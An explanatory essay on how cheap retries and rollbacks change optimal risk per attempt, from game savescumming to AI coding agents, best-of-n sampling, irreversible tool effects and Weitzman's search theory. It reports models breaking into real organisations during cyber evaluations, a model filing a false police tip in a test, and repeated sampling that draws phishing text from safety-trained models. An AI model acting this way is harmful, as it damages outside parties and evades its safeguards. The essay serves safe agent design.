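# How cheap retries change the best level of risk for each attempt

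## One decision, many attempts: the two opposing arguments

A retry is another attempt at the same action from the same starting point. A video game player who loses a dangerous fight loads an earlier save and fights again. A chatbot user who dislikes a reply presses a button to get another. A programmer returns a software agent, an AI model that edits files and runs commands on its own, to an earlier checkpoint and lets it start over. When retrying takes little time, effort or money, the best level of risk for each attempt changes, and there are two opposing arguments about the direction. Each attempt should be bolder than a one-time decision if failed attempts leave nothing behind and only the best one counts. But if an attempt can do lasting damage, each one should be more careful, because even a rare harm becomes almost certain over many attempts.

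### The attempt, the restoration and the acceptor

Gamers use the word "savescumming" for restoring a saved state after each bad result until a good one comes. The technology site MakeUseOf traces the term to players of roguelikes, a family of games descended from the 1980 dungeon game Rogue. Death in a roguelike is permanent, so these players thought it "scummy" to escape it by reloading. Players of NetHack, one of Rogue's descendants, do it by copying the save file to another directory and copying it back after they die, which NetHack Wiki's *Save scumming* calls cheating. Other games let players reload without copying files. In Fallout 3, a character with poor speaking skills has a low chance of talking someone into paying more for a quest, but the player can reload until the attempt succeeds.

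Glenn Wichman, one of Rogue's three creators, told an audience of roguelike fans why the game didn't let players undo bad outcomes by restoring a saved game. An unknown potion might help or hurt the player. If the player can save, drink the potion, and restore the game when it turns out to be bad, drinking it is no longer a gamble. According to Kotaku, Wichman called what the designers wanted "consequence persistence", and permanent death was only one example of it.

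All these cases have three parts. An *attempt* is one sampling of the action from the starting point, and $n$ is the number of attempts. A *restoration* is a return to the starting point. An *acceptor* is the person, test or scoring model that determines whether to keep an attempt or make another. In Fallout 3 the acceptor is the player. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, describes the same arrangement in a collection of staff tips on using its software agent, Claude Code. For tedious code changes, its data scientists treat the agent like a "slot machine". They save their work, let the agent run for 30 minutes, then accept the result or start fresh. They say starting over often works better than fixing the agent's mistakes.

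In *best-of-n*, a close relative of savescumming, someone makes all $n$ attempts and keeps the one the acceptor scores highest. When every attempt either succeeds or fails, both methods succeed equally often within $n$ attempts, but the savescummer stops at the first success.

A retry in the strict sense is an attempt made with no memory of earlier ones. Human players rarely retry this way, and AI agents don't always do so either. Phan, Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *TextQuests*, had language models play 25 text adventures, saved the game at every step and let the models return to any earlier point. Play improved notably, but the models could still see the full history of the session, so some of the gain may have come from learning rather than from another chance to get lucky. The rewind menu in Claude Code allows retries with or without memory. According to Anthropic's documentation,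 a user can restore both the code and the conversation, which removes the failed attempt from the agent's view, or restore only the code and keep the conversation. Neither option undoes everything the agent may have changed. An agent with no memory of earlier attempts cannot tell its first attempt from its fifth, a condition decision theorists call *imperfect recall*. It therefore has to use the same *policy*, a rule for choosing what to do that may involve randomness, on every attempt.

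Repeating the same choice also helps only if its random outcome can change. The strategy game XCOM 2 fixes its dice rolls at the start of each level, so a shot that missed will miss again after a reload. *AlphaDefect* (2026), a paper on an AI player for the sequel to the card game Slay the Spire, explains that a player who quits a fight in the original game and continues it gets the same random outcomes. The player learns which cards are coming and can plan around them, but repeating the same moves a hundred times gives the same result as making them once. The calculations that follow assume independent draws.

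### The case for boldness

Suppose a safe action always earns a reward of 5, while a bold action earns 10 with probability 0.2 and otherwise earns nothing. In a single attempt, the bold action earns $0.2 \times 10 = 2$ on average, so anyone who wants the highest average reward will choose the safe action.

Now let the player make $n$ attempts and keep the best. All $n$ bold attempts fail with chance $0.8^n$, so the bold action is worth

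$$10(1 - 0.8^n).$$

That comes to 3.6 with two attempts, 4.88 with three and 5.90 with four. The safe action is still worth 5, because it gives the same result on every attempt. With four or more attempts, the player should be bold every time.

In general, if the acceptor makes no mistakes, $n$ attempts are worth $R(1-(1-g)^n)$, where $g$ is the *good rate*, the chance that one attempt is both good and accepted, and $R$ is the reward such an attempt brings. This value doesn't depend on the size of the failures. If the zero in the example were a loss of 1,000, the bold action would be worth exactly as much as before, provided the player could also restore the game after the last attempt and leave with nothing. Bets with unfavorable odds also become attractive. In a game with a casino, a player can stake everything on black, saving after each win and reloading after each loss, and the house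 edge no longer matters.

Retry costs and memory both change the threshold. Every attempt has a *retry cost* $c$ in money, time or computation. Four bold attempts cost $3c$ more than one safe attempt, so their advantage of 0.90 disappears once $c$ exceeds about 0.30. Memory makes the bold action more attractive, because a player who remembers having failed can try it once and then fall back on the safe one. This strategy is worth $0.2 \times 10 + 0.8 \times 5 = 6$ with only two attempts.

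### The case for caution

Suppose instead that each attempt has a chance of 0.001 of causing a harm that nobody can undo, such as wiping the only copy of a file. This is *persistent harm*: damage that remains even if the acceptor rejects the attempt. Write $q$ for its chance per attempt and $D$ for its size. All $n$ attempts avoid the harm with chance $(1-q)^n$, so the chance that it has happened at least once is

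$$1 - (1-q)^n.$$

At $q = 0.001$, this probability passes one half at the 693rd attempt, and reaches 63% after 1,000 attempts and 99% after about 4,600. This rise is called *tail amplification*. A single attempt at odds of a thousand to one may be sensible, but choosing a policy for thousands of attempts is a different decision, even though each attempt looks the same.

Researchers who study AI systems at scale use the same formula. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines the aggregate risk of $n$ queries as $1 - \prod_i (1-p_i)$, where $p_i$ is the chance that query $i$ produces the bad behaviour. This equals the expression above when all the chances are equal. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance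 of a harmful output, and writes $1-(1-\varepsilon)^n \approx n\varepsilon = 1$. That approximation is good only when $n\varepsilon$ is small. Here, the *expected number* of harmful outputs is one a day, but the chance of at least one on a given day is 63%.

Real rates are harder to estimate than this. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests in July 2026 and found six in which a model had broken into the systems of real organisations, or about one run in 23,500. But we can't treat that figure as a fixed $q$ for every run, because four of the six runs were attempts at the same exercise and hit the same company, and all six depended on an internet connection that should not have been there. A later and much larger search raised the number of separate incidents from three to four,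 according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

### One formula, two readings

The two arguments rest on the same piece of arithmetic, the chance that an event happens at least once in $n$ tries.

| Attempts | Value of the bold action | Chance that the persistent harm has happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.1% |
| 4 | 5.90 | 0.4% |
| 10 | 8.93 | 1.0% |
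| 100 | 10.00 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 10.00 | 63% |
| 4,600 | 10.00 | 99% |

The event in the middle column is a success, and the player needs only one. The event in the right-hand column is a harm, which also has to happen only once to do the damage. The values in the two columns change at different rates only because 0.2 is much larger than 0.001.

An experiment by Angell and colleagues can be read both ways. They took 313 harmful requests, for instance for a deceptive email that tricks people into revealing their banking details, and put them to five language models with safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its single most probable reply to each request, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful answer. When the researchers sampled 10,000 replies per request, 74.0% of the requests got at least one. A scammer who keeps asking loses almost nothing with each refusal and needs one usable answer,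 so for the scammer these figures are a case for persistence. The developer of the model faces the same figures as a case for caution, because the one usable answer stays in the scammer's hands however many refusals came before it. (Repetition does not make every harm likely, though. For about a quarter of the requests, 10,000 tries produced nothing harmful at all.)

### Four fates of an outcome

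So how bold to be depends on both the chance of an outcome and what happens to that outcome afterwards. There are four possibilities for what happens to it.

An outcome is *rejected and erased* when the acceptor rejects the attempt and the restoration removes every trace of it, leaving only the retry cost $c$. Examples are the lost fight in a reloaded game and the half-finished code that Anthropic's data scientists throw away after 30 minutes, if the agent changed nothing else.

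An outcome can be *rejected but persisting*. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes an example. In July 2026 Anthropic set a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the model filled in the form, indicating that it might have information about a case. Ending the test did not withdraw the tip. When Anthropic told the police about it in October, they found it still in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. $D$ was small here, but a less obvious falsehood could have wasted investigators' time on a real case.

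An outcome can be *accepted and good*, which happens with chance $g$ per attempt and brings the reward $R$.

Finally, an outcome can be *accepted and faulty*. An *accepted fault* is a bad outcome that the acceptor keeps because it looks good. Its chance per attempt is $b$, and the loss it causes is $L$. For example, a video game player may save at what seems a good moment and discover later that the game can no longer be won from there. The risk is greater when the acceptor cannot inspect what it accepts. Anthropic's data scientists had Claude Code write a 5,000-line TypeScript application to display data about model performance, though by their own account they know very little of that programming language. Someone in that position will notice a blank screen and ask for another attempt, but may well accept a chart that looks fine and plots the wrong average.

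The acceptor keeps an attempt with chance $g + b$ and rejects it with chance $1 - g - b$. The chance $q$ is not part of this split, because both accepted and rejected attempts can cause persistent harm. For example, an agent may deliver sound code but also email a customer along the way. The four fates therefore describe outcomes rather than whole attempts, because one attempt can have several outcomes, each with its own fate.

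### Two senses of risk

The word "risk" can hide the disagreement between the two arguments because people use it in two senses. Classical theories of choice describe an option by its mean (the average result) and its variance (how widely results spread around that average), and they call the variance risk. March and Shapira (1987), in *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking*, found that executives instead see risk mainly as how badly things could turn out.

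The two senses of risk can rank the same pair of actions differently. The bold action above yields 10 or nothing, with a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 4 and a worst result of zero. A second action always yields 5 but has a 0.001 chance of also causing an irreversible loss of 100. Its average is 4.9 and its standard deviation is about 3.2. The bold action is riskier by spread, but the second is riskier by the chance of a very bad outcome. Retries help only with the bold action, because the player can erase its bad results. Someone who makes 1,000 attempts at the second action and keeps the best ends up with a single payoff of 5 and, on average, one loss of 100.

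*Riskiness*, or *boldness*, refers both to how widely the outcomes of one attempt spread and to how often very bad ones occur. Sometimes one can change without the other. A coding agent that works on a sealed copy of a project can try a drastic redesign, because at worst someone deletes the copy, and the same agent can still ask permission before it sends an email. The two arguments do not conflict there, since the boldness and the caution apply to different actions. They do conflict when a single setting changes the chances of good and bad outcomes together. Raising a language model's temperature, which makes it choose less probable words more often, may produce a larger number of brilliant answers, but also of useless and dangerous ones. The best setting then depends on $g$ and $R$ weighed against $q$, $D$, $b$, $L$ and $c$.

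## Finding out what a retry erases and what it leaves behind

The chance $q$ and the size $D$ cover only harm that remains after an attempt is rejected, so anyone deciding how bold an attempt should be first has to know which of its effects would remain. An undo feature may reverse only some of them. For example, the rewind menu in Claude Code reverses the agent's direct edits to files but, according to Anthropic's documentation, not the changes it makes to them through shell commands. If a shell command overwrites a file, every later attempt starts with the overwritten file.

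### Questions to ask about each effect

Listing effects works better than listing actions, because one action can have several effects. An agent that marks an order as shipped changes a row in a database, and may also trigger an email to the customer and lower a stock count that another program reads. An effect counts as erased if, after the restoration, the world is the same as if the attempt had never happened.

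Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for exact restoration, and their experiments suggest a fourth. As questions, they are:

1. Does a complete record of the earlier state exist, such as a version history or a copy made before the attempt?
2. Can the person or program running the retry write that state back without anyone else's help?
3. Has anyone outside seen, received or acted on the change?
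4. Has anyone else changed the same file or record since?

An audit log may show exactly what a customer's access rights were, which meets the first condition, but that isn't enough if only an administrator can restore them. A public message fails the third condition because its readers still know what it said after it's deleted.

The fourth question is easy to forget because a restoration can look perfect and still erase someone else's work. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, let a second writer change a different paragraph, and then put the original file back. This erased the second writer's work in all four versions of the test. A three-way merge, which compares the original, the agent's version and the current file, removed only the agent's edit. When both writers had changed the same line, the merge stopped and left the file unchanged. In a database test, the agent created a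 table, someone else added a row to it, and deleting the table also deleted the row. Comparing the database with its starting state would not have revealed the loss, because the two were identical.

What a retry erases and leaves behind also depends on circumstances that the name of an action doesn't reveal. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs that contained unsaved text and reopened them. Text in a plain box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and text in a richer editor didn't come back in any of them. The only reliable way to find out what will return is to test the restoration on something unimportant.

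Tools usually come with little information about whether their actions can be undone. Many agents reach outside software through the Model Context Protocol, a shared interface that lets each tool carry four yes-or-no hints about its behaviour. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) collected the hints of 98,291 tools in July 2026. About a quarter of the tools had no hints, and only 12.9% had a usable one about whether the tool destroys anything. The interface has no hint for whether an action can be undone, or how. When this is unknown, the cautious choice is to assume that the effect persists, as Waghmare and Sufi's software does for any action it doesn't recognise.

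### The agent's state and the state of the world

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) divides what an attempt changes into two layers. The first is the agent's own state, which consists of the conversation so far, what it has read and what it has concluded. For a language model this state is text, which a program can always cut back to an earlier point. The second is the state of the world, which a program can restore only in part, depending on what the agent did. Computing time and money spent on the model belong to neither layer. They can't be recovered, and they make up the retry cost $c$.

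Restoring only the first layer is common. Google's *Rewind sessions for agents* describes a feature in Google's agent-building toolkit that restores the current session's data, but not data that the application keeps across sessions or attaches to a user. The developer has to repair any outside system that the agent changed. The undone requests stay in the log, but the model no longer receives them.

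Rewinding an agent to an earlier state creates a risk that it will repeat an action. If the agent sent an invoice after that point, the customer still has the invoice, but the agent no longer has any record of sending it and may send another.

### Four classes of effect

A program between the agent and the outside world can hold back some effects until the acceptor approves the attempt. For example, an email can wait in an outbox, and file changes can wait in a staging area. If the acceptor rejects the attempt, the program discards them, so there is nothing to undo.

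A *reversible* effect happens at once, but another action can exactly undo it. For example, an agent can delete a file it created or switch off a setting it switched on. Both classes of effect leave only the retry cost, provided the four questions have the right answers.

Effects that are *reversible at a cost* leave a bounded loss, such as the fee for cancelling a hotel room. If every rejected attempt incurs the fee, it raises $c$. If only some attempts incur it, the fee is a persistent harm of size $D$.

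An *irreversible* effect is one that no later action can undo or adequately compensate for, such as a settled payment or the deletion of the only copy of a file.

People disagree about whether some actions are reversible. Zhai and colleagues count a sent email as reversible at a cost, because the sender can follow it with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi count any message intended for outsiders as irreversible. Both can be right, depending on what the email says. A correction repairs most of the damage from a wrong meeting time, but it can't undo the disclosure of somebody's medical history.

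Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools and found that 62% change nothing. Of the other 203, they rated the effects of 115 (57%) as irreversible and only 31 as exactly restorable. These draft ratings probably understate severity, because when one of the two reviewed 148 of them with AI assistance, 67 moved to a more severe class and only six to a milder one.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives a much lower figure because it counts actions instead of available tools. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls (requests by a model to run outside software), 0.8% appeared irreversible. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where most of the work is on files. Claude classified the calls, and Anthropic couldn't always tell whether an action was real or simulated.

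Even when nearly every step can be undone, a long attempt may well contain something a retry can't take back. If irreversible calls were spread evenly, an attempt with 100 calls would have a 55% chance of containing at least one. They surely aren't spread evenly, and most irreversible actions do no harm, so this figure is not an estimate of $q$.

### Booking a trip with Atomix

Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, built a program that sits between agents and their tools and treats each class differently. In their example, an agent books a holiday by reserving a flight, a hotel and a rental car, and then emails a confirmation. The flight reservation is refundable, the hotel charges a cancellation fee, and nobody can unsend the email.

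Atomix lets the reservations go through immediately, so the agent sees real confirmations. It holds the email and reports it to the agent as queued. When the agent has finished, Atomix closes the list of effects and checks that no earlier work on the same bookings is still under way and that nothing the agent relied on has changed. If both checks pass, it *commits*, which makes the reservations final and sends the email. If the flight booking fails, it cancels the other reservations, starting with the latest, and discards the email.

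The cancelled hotel room may still cost money. Atomix labels each effect of an abandoned trip as clean, leaked or unresolved, and the fee counts as unresolved. Cancelling also can't change what other people saw while the bookings existed. Another traveller may have found the last room taken and gone elsewhere.

Trofimov and Novikov describe a trip that goes wrong without such precautions. An agent with a budget of 1,500 euros books a 900-euro flight and a 700-euro hotel in parallel to save time. Both bookings succeed, and together they exceed the budget. The agent cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable, so the traveller has paid 900 euros for a trip that isn't happening. A free price quote, or a reservation that expires automatically, would have let the agent add up the prices before it bought anything.

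Mohammadi and colleagues tested whether holding the email works. They used a workflow that had to be abandoned for one of five reasons: a tool failed, another branch won, the agent had relied on outdated information, the result failed a final check, or a step timed out. They ran 100 trials for each reason, so they tested every method on 500 emails that should not go out.

| Method | Invalid emails that got out | Share |
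|---|---|---|
| Atomix, holding the email until commit | 0 of 500 | 0% |
| Checkpoint replay | 200 of 500 | 40% |
| Atomix, with irreversible effects mislabelled | 300 of 500 | 60% |
| Compensation after the fact | 400 of 500 | 80% |
| No protection | 500 of 500 | 100% |

Checkpoint replay restores the workflow's own state and runs the steps again. It leaked emails when a tool failed or a step timed out, because the repeated step sent another one. Compensation lets each action happen and runs a matching undo action if something fails later, but it can't undo an email that has already arrived. All the methods delivered the 500 intended emails, so Atomix didn't reach zero leaks by blocking everything.

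The percentages depend heavily on the experiment's design. Checkpoint replay leaked in 40% of trials because two of the five reasons for abandoning an attempt made it leak, and each reason accounted for a fifth of the trials. In a system where every abandoned attempt ended in a timeout, it would have leaked every time. Like Atomix, two older techniques leaked nothing, but they needed more custom code for the email tool.

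The mislabelling result matters most for anyone making a list of effects. With the wrong label, the same program never put the email in the queue, and most of the protection disappeared. Listing an irreversible effect as reversible is therefore dangerous because the effect is no longer held back, whereas holding a harmless effect only wastes some time. *SPECMEM* (2026) applies the same rule to a system that saves time by running tools before it has verified that the call is correct. The system runs only the tools marked as safe early and makes irreversible ones wait, even though many of those calls would have been right.

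Some effects can't be held, because the agent must act to get the information that would justify the action. Trofimov and Novikov give the example of an agent negotiating a price, which has to send an offer to learn how the other side reacts. Holding also doesn't guarantee that several irreversible effects happen together. If Atomix releases a payment and then a confirmation, the payment may go through and the confirmation fail. Nor does holding stop a bad email that the acceptor approves, since that error is an accepted fault.

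### Effects that are not tool calls

Atomix can hold only the calls that pass through it, and some effects don't come from such calls. A chatbot user who rejects a reply and asks for another has already read the first one. If it gave away the end of a novel, no later reply can undo that. Later replies also can't take back the scammer's one usable phishing email. *Cordon* (2026), which describes another system of this kind, therefore counts the final output to the user as an external effect, alongside messages and network requests.

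Whether a retry erases a rejected attempt depends on who sees it. If a scoring model compares ten drafts and a person sees only the winner, no one remembers the other nine, so bold drafts can be safe. The same best-of-10 procedure can be risky for bold drafts if the person compares all ten, because every draft has then been delivered.

Reading can also leave traces. A request for a web page goes to somebody else's server, and the requested address may contain information from the user's files. Waghmare and Sufi's software therefore treats a web request as a possible disclosure once the agent has read any data, unless the destination is on an approved list.

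### How a restoration causes a duplicate

Computer systems have a standard protection against accidental repetition. A program attaches a unique number to a payment request, and if the bank receives the same number twice, it doesn't pay again. This works for ordinary programs, which send an identical request when they retry.

Language models write a new request on each retry. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that transfers \$500 to Bob. The transfer succeeds, but a faulty reply from the service that confirms receipts then crashes the agent, and the system restores it to a point before the transfer. With no memory of having paid, the agent makes up a new reference number and pays again. The bank records two legitimate payments, and Bob has \$1,000.

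Zheng and colleagues tested this with Claude Code running an open model, Qwen3-32B, and a simulated bank that checked for repeated numbers. The bank paid twice in all 10 trials with a restoration and in none of the 10 without one, so the duplicates came from the restoration and not from a general tendency of the model to repeat itself. Ten trials are few, so the 95% confidence interval for the rate of double payment after a restoration extends down to about 69%. The researchers also placed the restoration point just before the payment. The experiment therefore reveals little about how often real agents crash at that point, though it strongly supports the conclusion that restoring them there leads to a second payment.

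The cause is the same variation that makes retries useful, but here it changes the number the bank relies on. Setting the model's temperature to zero, so that it always picks the most probable word, doesn't reliably prevent this, because rounding errors in the hardware can still change the text.

One solution is to assign an identifier to the operation instead of the request, so that "pay this invoice" keeps the same identifier through every attempt. Zheng and colleagues propose a log of irreversible actions that survives the restoration. A second model would compare each new request with the log. If the amount and recipient matched an earlier payment, the agent would get the old confirmation and no money would move. They haven't built this yet, and the second model could make mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) compares several recovery systems of this type and concludes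 that all of them still require reconciling effects already released to outside services.

Zheng and colleagues looked at 12 widely used agent frameworks and coding tools and found at least 45 reports of unwanted repeated or leftover effects, with at least one report for each of the 12. In CrewAI, a team of agents ran twice and sent its emails again. In n8n, retries charged customers repeatedly. In Cursor, undoing one agent's work also reverted the work of unrelated agents. None of the 12 guarantees that an action happens exactly once. These failures do occur in practice, but we can't tell how often from the reports, since nobody counted the restorations that went well.

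Agents also restore earlier states much more often than people do. *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues, 2025) reports that at Neon, a cloud database service, agents created 20 times as many branches (separate copies for trying out changes) as humans and performed 50 times as many rollbacks. Easy retries are meant to be used this way for changes inside the database. But if one rollback in a thousand leaves something behind outside the database, agents will leave 50 times as many leftovers as humans. Research has paid less attention to these leftovers. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions, calls rollback "the rarest capability".

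### Signs that an effect has survived

The agent's own report is unreliable because the restoration may have removed its memory of the attempt. The evidence is in outside systems, such as the bank statement, the folder of sent mail, and the list of bookings. Most of the following signs correspond to entries in Trofimov and Novikov's catalogue of eight ways the effects of an agent's work can go wrong.

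- Two payments, orders or messages have the same content but different reference numbers. A search for repeated reference numbers will miss them, so it is better to search by amount, recipient and date.
- A refund has no matching payment. This happens when an agent gets no reply to a payment request, assumes that the payment went through and reverses it.
- Reservations, accounts or files belong to an attempt that lost. They are most likely when several attempts run in parallel, since each may reserve its own room before anyone picks a winner.
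- A record shows a result that the acceptor rejected. An order may still say "shipped" in the stock system after a rewind has reset the agent's own notes.
- A surviving message refers to something that no longer exists, such as an invitation to a meeting room that a rejected attempt reserved and then released.
- Somebody else's recent work is missing, although the file or database matches its saved version perfectly.
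- A person or company responds to something that was withdrawn. A supplier who received an offer may already have ordered materials, and cancelling the offer doesn't cancel that order.

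## How bold to be when failed attempts are erased

If every restoration is complete and the acceptor makes no mistakes, $q$ and $b$ are both zero. This case favours boldness more than any other, and the best level of risk depends only on the chance of success $g$, the reward $R$ and the cost $c$.

### Trying until it works

Suppose a player repeats the same bold attempt until it succeeds, and let $V$ be the value of this plan. The first attempt costs $c$. With chance $g$ it brings $R$, and with chance $1-g$ the player is back at the starting point, where the plan is again worth $V$:

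$$V = -c + gR + (1-g)V, \qquad\text{so}\qquad V = R - \frac{c}{g}.$$

In other words, the player always gets the reward in the end, and pays for $1/g$ attempts on average.

If the player could take a safe payoff $s$ instead, the bold plan is better when $R - c/g > s$, which means

$$g > \frac{c}{R-s}.$$

With $R = 10$, $s = 5$ and $c = 0.1$, the threshold is a 2% chance of success. At that chance, the plan takes 50 attempts on average and costs 5, so it breaks even with the safe payoff. At any higher chance, it beats the safe payoff. A player who gets only one attempt and can't take the safe payoff after failing would need a chance above 51%.

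Fifty attempts is only an average, and at 2% there is a 13% chance that the first 100 all fail. A player who has to stop after $n$ attempts, and who leaves with nothing if they all fail, expects only $(R - c/g)(1-(1-g)^n)$, which is 1.66 for 20 attempts at 2%. But if the player can still take the safe payoff $s$ after the last failure, the threshold is the same for any number of attempts. Each attempt costs $c$ and has a chance $g$ of improving the result by $R - s$, so it is worth making when $g(R-s) > c$.

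Cheaper retries also change which bold action is best. The table compares four actions, treating the safe one as an attempt that never fails and costs the same as the others.

| Action | One attempt, $c = 0.1$ | Until success, $c = 1$ | Until success, $c = 0.1$ | Until success, $c = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 for certain | **4.9** | 4 | 4.9 | 4.99 |
| 10 with chance 20% | 1.9 | **5** | 9.5 | 9.95 |
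| 12 with chance 5% | 0.5 | −8 | **10** | 11.8 |
| 20 with chance 0.5% | 0 | −180 | 0 | **18** |

Each tenfold drop in cost makes a bolder action the best choice. The long shot in the last row is a very bad choice at a cost of 1 but the best at 0.01.

### Weitzman's rule for what to try first

Economists know $R - c/g$ from search theory. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) describes a set of closed boxes, each with an unknown prize and a fee for opening it. The searcher can open as many as seem worthwhile, in any order, but keeps only the best prize. This is close to savescumming, except that the boxes differ and each can be opened only once.

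Weitzman's solution gives each box a *reservation price* $z$. This is the sure payoff that would leave the searcher indifferent between stopping with it and paying to open that one box. If prizes arrive immediately, $z$ solves

$$c = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(x - z,\, 0)\big],$$

where $x$ is the prize. The right-hand side is the average amount by which the box improves on $z$, counting disappointments as zero. The best strategy is to open the box with the highest reservation price, then the next highest, and to stop once the best prize so far is higher than the reservation price of every closed box.

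For a box that holds $R$ with chance $p$ and nothing otherwise, the equation gives a reservation price of $z = R - c/p$, which is also the value of trying until success. The two match because a saved game is an endless supply of identical boxes, and Weitzman explains that the reservation price is also what such a supply would be worth.

In Weitzman's main example, a research department is looking for a cheaper way to make a product. It can develop one or both of two technologies but will use only one. The interest rate is 10% per period.

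| | Alpha | Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of development | 15 | 20 |
| Time needed | 1 period | 2 periods |
| Savings | 100 or 55, equally likely | 240 with chance 0.2, otherwise 0 |
| Value if developed alone | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Value of the best plan that starts with it | 55.9 | 56.3 |

The department should develop omega first, even though alpha is cheaper, faster and less variable, with a higher average and a better worst case. If omega succeeds, the department saves the cost of alpha, which is still available if omega fails. Starting with alpha is worse because omega would still be worth developing after a result of 55, and after a result of 100 the department would stop searching and give up the chance of 240.

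The difference of 0.4 is small because omega's long wait greatly reduces its value at this interest rate. With discounting, the reservation prices are 58.0 for omega and 55.8 for alpha. If both results arrived immediately, they would be 140 and 70.

Outcomes below the reservation price have no effect on the order, because $\max(x-z, 0)$ is zero for all of them. Suppose alpha's worse result were 20 instead of 55. The best plan would then be worth only 45.8 instead of 56.3, but alpha's reservation price would still be 55.8 and omega would still go first. Weitzman's reasoning is that the department could develop alpha at any time, so the only reason to do it now is the chance of a result good enough to end the search. (Bad draws matter again if they can stop all further searching, as in the same paper's case of a gold-digging machine that may break down.)

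A wider spread around the same average raises the reservation price, because the high outcomes get higher and the searcher can ignore the low ones. For example, suppose three boxes each cost 5 to open and hold 50 on average. The reservation price is 45 for a box that certainly holds 50, 90 for one with an even chance of 100 or nothing, and 450 for one with a 10% chance of 500 and otherwise nothing. Weitzman concludes that low-probability, high-payoff options "should be prime candidates for early investigation", although they may be less likely to supply the prize the searcher keeps.

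### The best spread for n attempts

Many attempts, such as drafts of an essay or designs for a bridge, can be better or worse by degrees. Suppose the quality of one attempt follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the person making the attempts can choose $\sigma$. Bolder attempts have a larger $\sigma$ and are worse on average. The average quality is $m - \sigma^2/2$, which falls slowly at first and then faster as $\sigma$ grows.

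Let $\beta_n$ be the expected maximum of $n$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The best of $n$ attempts then has an expected quality of

$$m - \frac{\sigma^2}{2} + \beta_n\,\sigma.$$

The expected quality of the best attempt has slope $\beta_n - \sigma$ with respect to the spread $\sigma$, so it is highest at $\sigma = \beta_n$, where it equals $m + \beta_n^2/2$.

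| Attempts | Best spread $\sigma$ | Average attempt, relative to $m$ | Expected best attempt, relative to $m$ | Chance that one attempt is more than 5 below $m$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.56 | −0.16 | +0.16 | about 0% |
| 10 | 1.54 | −1.18 | +1.18 | 0.7% |
| 100 | 2.51 | −3.14 | +3.14 | 23% |

Any spread in results hurts if there is only one attempt. The best policy for 100 attempts makes the average attempt much worse, and nearly a quarter of the attempts are awful, but that doesn't matter here because the bad ones are discarded. The same policy would be a very bad choice for someone who had to accept the first result.

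With ten times as many attempts, the best spread is much less than ten times as large. The exact values also depend on how fast the average is assumed to fall as spread increases. If it fell twice as fast, every value in the second column would be half as large.

If attempts cost something, the person has to choose $n$ and $\sigma$ together. At a cost of 0.1 per attempt, the best plan is seven attempts with a spread of 1.35. At a cost of 0.01, it is about 90 attempts with a spread of 2.47.

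### When spread pays and when it doesn't

In the last calculation, spread could produce results better than anything the safe option offered. Nishimori and Parmas (2026), in *Retry Policy Gradients in Continuous Action Spaces*, studied a case where it can't. An agent chooses a number $a$ and earns $-a^2$, so the best action is 0, which earns 0. The agent draws $a$ from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and training adjusts both. The training objective, called ReMax, is the expected reward of the best of $M$ sampled actions.

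With $M = 1$, the average reward is $-\mu^2 - \sigma^2$, so training always reduces the spread. With several attempts and a mean that is off target, a small spread helps, because one of the samples will probably land closer to 0. For small $\sigma$, the objective is approximately

$$-\mu^2 + 2|\mu|\,\beta_M\,\sigma.$$

For example, if $\mu = 1$ and the agent has four attempts, raising $\sigma$ from 0 to 0.1 improves the expected best reward from −1 to about −0.81. With one attempt, the same change lowers it to −1.01. Nishimori and Parmas proved that, for any smooth reward that meets a mild technical condition, training increases $\sigma$ if $\sigma$ is sufficiently small, the agent has at least two attempts, and the reward has a nonzero slope at the mean.

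Yet the best policy is still $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 0$, for any number of attempts. An agent that always chooses 0 earns the maximum on the first try, so retries can't improve on it. Spread is useful only while $\mu$ differs from 0. By contrast, the usual way of encouraging exploration, a bonus for randomness, makes some randomness optimal even after the agent has found the best action.

The same thing happens with a door that has ten possible codes. A player who knows the code should enter it, but one who doesn't know it and forgets every failed attempt should guess at random. Ten random guesses have a 65% chance of opening the door, while repeating the same guess has a 10% chance however many times the player reloads the game.

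Retries also justify boldness when the outcome of an action is itself random. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) gives an example in which the reward is $x^2$ for $x$ between 0 and 1 and zero everywhere else, so the best results are just below 1. The agent chooses where to aim, but its shots scatter around that point with a standard deviation of 0.1. For a single attempt, the best aim is about 0.86, and about 8% of shots land above 1. If only the best of ten counts, the best aim is about 0.98, and roughly 42% land above 1. Without the scatter, the best aim would be 1.

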